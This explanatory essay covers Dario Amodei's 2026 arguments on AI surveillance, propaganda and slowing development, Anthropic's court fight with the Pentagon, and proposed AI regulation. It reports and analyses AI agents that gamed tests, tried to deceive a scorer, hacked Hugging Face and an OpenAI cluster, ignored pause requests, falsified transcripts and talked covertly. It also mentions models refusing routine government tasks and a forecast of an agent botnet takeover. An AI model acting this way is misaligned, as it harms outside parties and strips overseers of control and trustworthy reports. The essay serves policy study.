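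He also argues that large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, should sometimes count as crimes against humanity. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court defines these crimes as acts such as murder, torture and persecution committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A government that used AI to choose whom to imprison for their religion might already be guilty under this definition, though surveillance alone probably wouldn't qualify.

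Adding new crimes to the treaty would have little direct effect on the countries Amodei worries about most. Neither China nor the United States is a member, and a new crime would bind only the members that accept it. The United Nations Security Council can refer a case involving a non-member, but either China or the United States could veto the referral. Any definition would also have to distinguish the surveillance Amodei condemns from the large-scale spying he wants democracies to do abroad.

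Amodei mainly wants to create an international taboo, which can influence even governments that no court can reach. In June he suggested a more practical incentive, a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and require its members to reject AI-powered repression. This might lead a country to accept limits at home if it depends on imported chips and wants to join. It would be harder to use against the United States, which the coalition could hardly exclude.

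### Why propaganda is harder to restrict

Amodei treats mass propaganda as seriously as mass surveillance, but he proposes very little to prevent it. None of his four civil liberties proposals from June deals with it. In January, apart from the red line and the idea of an international crime, he suggested only that AI companies might promise not to use their products to manipulate public opinion in their favour.

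A law against AI propaganda in the United States would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects political speech even when it is one-sided and often when it is false. A general ban on persuasive chatbots would probably fail in court, because it would also stop candidates and charities from using them to make their case. Even if courts upheld the ban, it could be dangerous, since officials would decide which arguments counted as propaganda, and an unscrupulous government could use that power against its critics.

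Restricting the government's own speech would be easier, because the First Amendment doesn't give agencies a right to free speech. For decades, spending laws have barred agencies from using public money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress hasn't authorised. Congress could go further and forbid agencies to use AI to covertly influence Americans' political views, while still allowing them to answer questions about taxes or vaccines. A leader could get around this by asking a friendly company or political group to run an influence campaign instead, and restricting that group's speech would raise the First Amendment problem again.

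The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban goes further than anything Amodei proposes, but it would be hard to apply to politics, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Since the experiments so far show only small effects from covert persuasion, it makes sense to restrict surveillance first. But Amodei thinks AI could eventually brainwash most people, and he has no plan for stopping a government from doing it.

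## What happened when Anthropic and the US military disagreed over surveillance?

Congress hasn't passed the surveillance limits Amodei wants, but Anthropic had already written one into its contracts with the US military. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, ordered the company to remove it. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

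### What the contract allowed

Much of the public evidence about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these as deals to build prototypes for everything from logistics to warfighting.

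Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either restriction. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic couldn't change it or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores either.

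### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to a military platform called GenAI.mil, the Defense Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording over the next three months. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services.

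Amodei opposed autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic's main objection here was that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would ever have a veto over his department. If Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile,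 since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to national defence.

Amodei publicly refused in a statement on 26 February. He said that Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and that its contracts had never included either use. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

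The department held that the law and elected officials should decide this. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Anthropic is not elected. The department also considered the restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

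The department also had a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and in a follow-up on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied wanting one. Still, a commander who might need an exception within minutes has good reason to dislike that arrangement. Amodei should have some sympathy with this, since he lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power.

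Anthropic's argument depends on the difference between what is illegal and what it considers mass surveillance. Suppose the department bought the location records of millions of Americans and asked Claude to list everyone who regularly attends protests. If the department's lawyers thought the purchase was lawful, a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this, but Anthropic's contract would not. The example is plausible because the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data that included Americans and didn't believe it needed a warrant.

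So the department was wrong to treat the surveillance restriction as redundant. Its better argument was that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature. Anthropic wrote the restriction itself, and "mass surveillance" is vague enough for the two sides to disagree about what it covers. Each side could reasonably refuse a deal on the other's terms, and if they had simply ended the contract, there would have been little to sue over.

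### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military and sell Claude through their marketplaces.

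OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. One of the laws he used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, for instance by hiding a harmful function in it. His department justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

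That day the press published an internal message in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the department of lying about their deal and called its safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the message.

### Two courts, two answers

Different courts review actions taken under the two laws Hegseth had used (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March.

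In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. By then the department had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into a running model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had imposed the measures without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his legal powers.

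The government's behaviour supports Lin's conclusion about its motive. In February, Scientific American quoted a senior official who promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing the government's hand. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, which would be odd if they believed the company might sabotage its models. Lin still left the department free to choose another supplier.

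The appeals court in Washington was much more deferential and refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to its reasoning as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

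Lin's findings only partly answer this. Anthropic can't switch off a model that the department is already running, but the model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help the agency fix the problem. The department will also keep needing new models. Katsas said at the hearing in May that AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A finding about today's Claude therefore offers limited reassurance about the next one.

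But the department tests each new model before using it, and a rival's model might refuse tasks too. Unreliability is a much better reason to buy something else than to use a law about sabotage. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

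In the strongest reply, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty justifies replacing Claude, including where contractors have built it into military systems, but not telling those contractors to stop using Claude for everything else.

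On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the designation upheld in Washington keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's order blocks the broader ban on dealing with Anthropic.

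### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI's first agreement allowed all lawful uses and mostly restated laws the department already had to follow. After heavy criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides amended it within days. The wording OpenAI published in early March bars the department from intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking or monitoring them with personal data bought from companies.

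On its face, that would bar the department from using purchased location records to list protesters. It is also more explicit about purchased data than a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans". But the ban applies "consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it forbids only what is already illegal. A ban on deliberate surveillance also might not protect Americans whose records turn up in a bulk search for foreigners.

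According to press reports in April, Google's agreement for classified work allows any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the department could analyse purchased data in bulk as long as a person supervised the work. The wording is considerably weaker than OpenAI's and probably wouldn't stop such an analysis. Google reportedly also has no veto over lawful operations.

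xAI accepted the department's demand as well. If its contract says nothing more than "all lawful uses", it allows bulk analysis of purchased data for as long as buying and analysing the data remain lawful.

On 1 May the department announced agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and four other companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Their terms could differ from the wording made public in March and April. The documents Biddle obtained include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but many are heavily redacted, and in September he was still waiting for equivalent documents for the other companies.

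### How much can a contract protect people?

Anthropic kept its restriction and lost the department as a customer. Constantin reports that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest that month. One company's refusal can therefore delay a government and cost it money, but it can't prevent a use that competitors are willing to support. A refusal by all four companies would have been much harder to get around. Anthropic's refusal may still have had some indirect effect, because it drew attention to surveillance just as OpenAI was signing, and OpenAI then obtained stronger wording.

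Even good wording is hard to enforce when the work is secret. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only if the department admitted it or an insider came forward. OpenAI said it would run its own safety systems, which could give it more control if they work as described. But a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on. A company that discovered a violation might have to go to court while the surveillance continued.

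The case also gives other suppliers a reason to avoid such terms. Anthropic warned that the penalties could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Its revenue still grew sharply, and Lin's early order limited the damage, but a smaller company might have given in or gone bankrupt. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. If the Washington ruling stands, even companies that have never criticised the government will have good reason to fear it.

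Nothing made public so far shows that the department planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or that Anthropic's restriction ever prevented it. The dispute also covered autonomous weapons and involved a great deal of political hostility, so the government might have reacted less harshly to a restriction on surveillance alone. Neither court settled whether the government may analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk. If Congress banned that, the ban would apply whichever company's model the department used.

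## Why does he now say AI development must slow down?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what people may do with an AI model. Amodei's case for slowing down starts from what AI systems might do without anyone asking them to. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues roughly as follows:

1. AI now does so much of the work of building better AI that models have been improving drastically faster since about the summer. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
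2. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.
3. A more capable group that was just as badly aligned could do catastrophic damage, and might exist within 6 to 12 months.
4. Researchers can learn how to prevent this by studying current models, but they need time.
5. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, so companies should improve their models more slowly.

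### What changed after January

In his January essay, Amodei rejected substantially slowing AI development as untenable. But he saw a decent chance that "much more significant action" would eventually be justified. That would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and enough detail to write rules that might help. Until then, he wanted limited rules.

By September he thought he had the evidence. Many people in the industry had reached the same conclusion before him. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by 30 July. It urged Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development.

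Amodei changed his mind about slowing down after AI progress accelerated over the summer and after the incident with OpenAI's agents. Fast progress alone doesn't explain the change. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", but he had also described progress as exponential in January, when he rejected slowing down.

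Neither removes his January objection that others would carry on. He hopes agreements between companies and between governments will deal with it, and thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

### AI that builds AI

Amodei's first concern is recursive self-improvement, his name for the feedback loop he described in January, in which AI builds better AI. Whether the loop accelerates out of control depends on how much AI research the systems can do themselves.

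In January, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This makes research less than ten times faster, because programming is only part of a research team's work. Suppose programming used to take half of the team's time, and AI now does 90% of it instantly. The team still has 55% of its old work left, so it works about 1.8 times as fast. To speed up much more, it would also need AI to choose better experiments, or to learn as much from experiments that use less compute.

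There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't easily judge by how much. Amodei cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own work as evidence of the recent acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, in which the newest models exceeded an already steep trend, are independent evidence of fast progress, but they cover only one set of skills and don't show what caused the improvement.

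Even a modest acceleration makes safety work harder. If models start improving twice as fast, they will advance as much during a one-year safety project as they used to in two years, and the project's results may apply to models that nobody uses any more.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

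The fullest public accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one left a request for help in a shared system that supplied the agents with software, and others found it. This grew into a message board on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

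The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that they did this mainly to understand the scoring program, not to steal answers. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

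OpenAI's security team noticed the attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they obtained their flags.

Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Some of the evidence supports this. Agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then did so after another agent posted "GO". But OpenAI also describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A few called the attack unethical and refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. "Collective" is a fair description, but "fanatically devoted"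 overstates how united the agents were.

The incident also bears on a theory that Amodei had criticised in January, that training will inevitably make capable models seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He considered this far too confident and preferred a looser version, in which models develop many strange behaviours and some turn out to be persistent and destructive. The July attack is a good example of the looser version. It also gives the stronger theory some support, since OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering credentials and access that might be useful to the group. However, they were still trying to get a high test score, which is far from a general drive for power.

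The two accounts agree on the main facts, and METR's is somewhat independent. Its three investigators, one of them from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. A more serious weakness is that the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied on AI agents that often made mistakes. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this much.

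In *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, Franzen (2026) describes another case. Agents, apparently OpenAI's, left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. Amodei says less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

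### Would better safeguards have been enough?

A reader of OpenAI's account could disagree with Amodei and conclude that AI companies need better security rather than slower progress. OpenAI had tested its models with reduced safeguards to see what they could do. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

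People missed warnings as well. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed.

So ordinary precautions would probably have prevented much of the harm, and companies can take them without slowing anything down. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors, so we should expect that they would have caught it, and they might do worse against something new. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

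The repairs took time too. OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now says companies should pace capability development when their safeguards fall behind. OpenAI's response supports Amodei's argument better than the attack itself does. The company already had useful safeguards but hadn't extended them to its most dangerous tests, and it caught up only by delaying other work. A company that fears losing its lead has a strong reason not to accept such delays voluntarily.

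### The botnet forecast

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, so between March and September 2027, a group of AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet that is hard to remove. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is at least 20 times the White House's estimate of about $10 billion for NotPetya, the 2017 attack often described as the costliest cyberattack in history.

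Some of the abilities needed to create the botnet already exist. The agents in July found previously unknown flaws and combined them, and Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The botnet wouldn't need to run an AI model on every hijacked device, because a small program can wait for instructions, as in ordinary botnets.

The agents themselves need powerful computers, however, which their developer could switch off unless the agents had copied the model somewhere else. Taking over "the entire internet" would also mean controlling billions of devices that run different software, while operators of large networks disconnected infected machines and fixed the flaws. Amodei doesn't put a probability on the forecast, and it is the weakest part of his argument.

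He also assumes that future agents will be about as badly aligned as those in July. That could be too pessimistic, since developers are trying to fix the misalignment. But it could also be too optimistic, since OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

His conclusion would hold even if agents couldn't damage the whole internet, though. A group of agents that did a tenth of the damage he fears would still do more than NotPetya did. Developers also may not get another warning that does so little harm. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

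### What would an extra year or two buy?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because researchers would have had no good way to use the time. The models couldn't act coherently as agents, and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

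OpenAI's investigation is a good example of what he means, because nobody could have learned its findings from a model too weak to organise a message board. OpenAI traced the incident to four patterns: cheating for higher scores, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. The company is now training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

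But his objection to the 2023 pause covers only laboratory research. Governments could have used the time to write laws, and companies to improve their security or let in outside inspectors. In June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and institutions that slow would have benefited most from an early start.

Whether a year or two is enough now depends on the goal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

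In September, Amodei said only that the time could greatly reduce the risk, which is compatible with both views. In November, he went further and wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rightly complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it. An extra year would probably help developers prevent failures like the one in July. It is much less clear that lessons from current models will apply to far more capable ones. Amodei himself warned in January that dangerous behaviour might not show up in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

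### Why he still rejects a full stop

Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training new models but spend longer making them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He rejects a complete stop partly because of the size of AI's benefits, which also matter to him personally. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

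He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own account even a slowdown could lead to many deaths. Heart disease, cancer and other chronic diseases kill more than 40 million people a year. If AI could prevent all those deaths and a slowdown delayed the cures by one year, roughly 40 million people would die who could have been saved. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If that chance is 10%, as Hubinger's estimate suggests, the delay would only have to bring it below 9.5%.

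These numbers are very rough, and the estimated harm from delay is probably too high, since even excellent treatments take years to reach everyone. But they show that someone can expect large benefits from AI and still support slowing down. They could also justify a much longer delay if each extra year kept reducing the risk enough. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if the talks fail. Amodei's preference for pacing over a pause therefore depends less on the benefits of AI than on whether other countries would stop too.

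### Do surveillance and propaganda support slowing down?

Amodei's argument for slowing AI development depends little on government misuse of AI, and he mostly proposes other remedies for surveillance and propaganda. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) notes that his June proposal would let the government block new models only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The five principles he proposed for legislation in November likewise regulate how companies develop AI, not what governments may do with it.

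When the danger is a foreign autocracy, Amodei and Anthropic cite surveillance as a reason to stay ahead in AI. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic makes Amodei's point that autocrats may no longer need human enforcers, and gives it as a reason for democracies to lead. In the part of the September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

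The two arguments come closest in a more general point. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate. In June, Anthropic had similarly wanted the world to have the option of slowing down so that "societal structures", as well as alignment research, could keep up, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). This reasoning could easily include new laws on surveillance. How much a delay would help depends on what existing models can already do:

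| Misuse | With existing models | Effect of slower development |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and sorting everyone's messages | Affordable for a large state | Very little |
| Finding opponents who hide their views | Possible, with many mistakes | Might delay more accurate lists |
| Changing most people's beliefs | Small shifts that mostly fade | Might delay far more persuasive systems, if they are possible |
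| Cyberattacks like those in Anthropic's September report | Already happening | Very little |
| Cyberattacks with much stronger models | Not yet widely possible | More time to fix flaws |
| Drone armies that need no soldiers | Still a forecast | Could delay the AI, but not the manufacturing of drones |

Slowing AI development would not stop the Malian surveillance platform or any model a government has already downloaded. It would do more against abuses that require abilities nobody has yet. Drone armies are the most important of these, because they could replace reluctant soldiers. They are a better reason for delay than reading people's messages, but a more speculative one.

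Even then, a delay helps only if someone uses it to restrict governments. Congress has been considering a ban on buying personal data without a warrant since 2021, so it could easily let another year or two go by without acting.

If pacing let officials hold back a company's new models, it would also give them another way to punish a refusal like Anthropic's in its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei's June proposal included safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and any law on pacing would need them too.

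## What rules and company commitments does he propose?

In June 2025, Amodei wanted the law to require AI companies to disclose how they test their models and what risks they find. By November 2026, he wanted the law to let the government stop a company from training a model.

### From disclosure to testing

Amodei proposed disclosure rules first because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. In his June 2026 essay, he argues that strict rules written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless work for companies while missing the real risks. If companies published their safety procedures and test results, lawmakers could wait for the evidence and then write rules for the worst dangers. After California and New York passed disclosure laws in 2025, Anthropic supported a similar one in Illinois in early 2026.

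The June essay goes much further, proposing that a qualified outside body test frontier models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

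Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside Amodei's essay. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the individual calculations that make up training), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties tied to worldwide annual revenue, and repeat offenders would pay more.

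The framework is less strict than the essay in one respect, because developers would test their own models and then hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the results. A good reviewer can catch bad reasoning but may miss a danger that the company never tested for.

The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for giving a public body the power to refuse approval, but it works less well for the tests themselves. Engineers know more about how aircraft fail than about how AI models fail, and some AI models, unlike aircraft, behave differently when an inspector is watching. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful AI systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He thought they might then need stricter rules, but that it was too early to write them.

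### The three-step plan

The attack on Hugging Face in July began during OpenAI's own tests, so a power to block releases would not have prevented it. The plan that Amodei published in September therefore starts inside the companies:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and they report incidents.
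2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in order, but agreements to slow down are worth little unless someone can check that companies keep them. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

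A law would avoid that difficulty. It would also bind companies that refused to join, and Amodei treats this as essential in his November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

### The five principles

The November essay is an outline for legislation, not a draft bill. Its five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

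| Principle | Who acts | What they check | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company | Alignment, monitoring and security | When it starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | It discloses serious incidents and gives sensitive details to evaluators or regulators |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outside testers | Biology, cyberattack, loss of control and other national security risks | For each frontier model | The government may block its release, training or internal use |
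| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors | Whether safety practices are adequate and work as described | All the time | They report independently on the company's practices |
| Speed limit | The company, under an agency's supervision | Whether a new model is significantly more capable | After training such a model | The company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models |
| Pacing the frontier | A qualified agency | Whether safety and security have kept up with capabilities | When a model reaches a capability threshold | The agency blocks training or deployment until they have |

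Risk assessments would now cover models that a company never sells because, as Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. But an assessment at the start of training has to rely on forecasts, since the model doesn't exist yet.

Parekh says that compulsory testing combined with capability thresholds comes close to a "license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. He considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks officials will have to make contested judgement calls because so little is known about assessing these risks. He is probably right, since officials would still have to rely on judgement if nobody had invented a reliable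 test, even if a fair procedure made them explain their decisions.

Amodei bases his proposal for embedded evaluators on bank supervision. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site, read internal records and can demand changes. Their presence isn't enough, however, as supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023 but didn't make the bank fix them in time.

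Anthropic's current evaluators have less independence than bank examiners, because the company invited them and no law gives them power over it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the problem. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, and METR was able to disclose the removals, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence it can't see. A regulator with a legal right to the full version could check that reading without publishing the evidence.

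### What the tests leave out

The four risks in the June testing plan do not include surveillance or persuasion. Five months earlier, Amodei had described both as tools that could keep a dictatorship in power.

Leaving out surveillance makes sense. Sorting citizens by loyalty takes the same skills as sorting customer complaints, so a developer couldn't remove the dangerous ability without ruining the product. Existing models are also already good enough for much of this work, so the civil liberties laws Amodei proposes separately are a better remedy.

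Leaving out persuasion is harder to defend, because researchers already know how to measure it. Testers could compare how much a new model shifts people's opinions with how much earlier models did. Models so far have differed only modestly in persuasiveness, so such a test would probably not have blocked any of them. But it could give early warning of the far more persuasive systems Amodei expects.

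In November he added "other key national security risks" to the list. Officials could interpret that phrase to include foreign propaganda, but they would be much less likely to use it against their own government.

### How much would a waiting period slow a company down?

AI companies have used AI for years to help build better AI, for example by writing code that filters training data. But a model could also build its own successor, which would build the next one, without any person understanding or intervening. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement, and he proposes a waiting period to prevent it without banning ordinary uses. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

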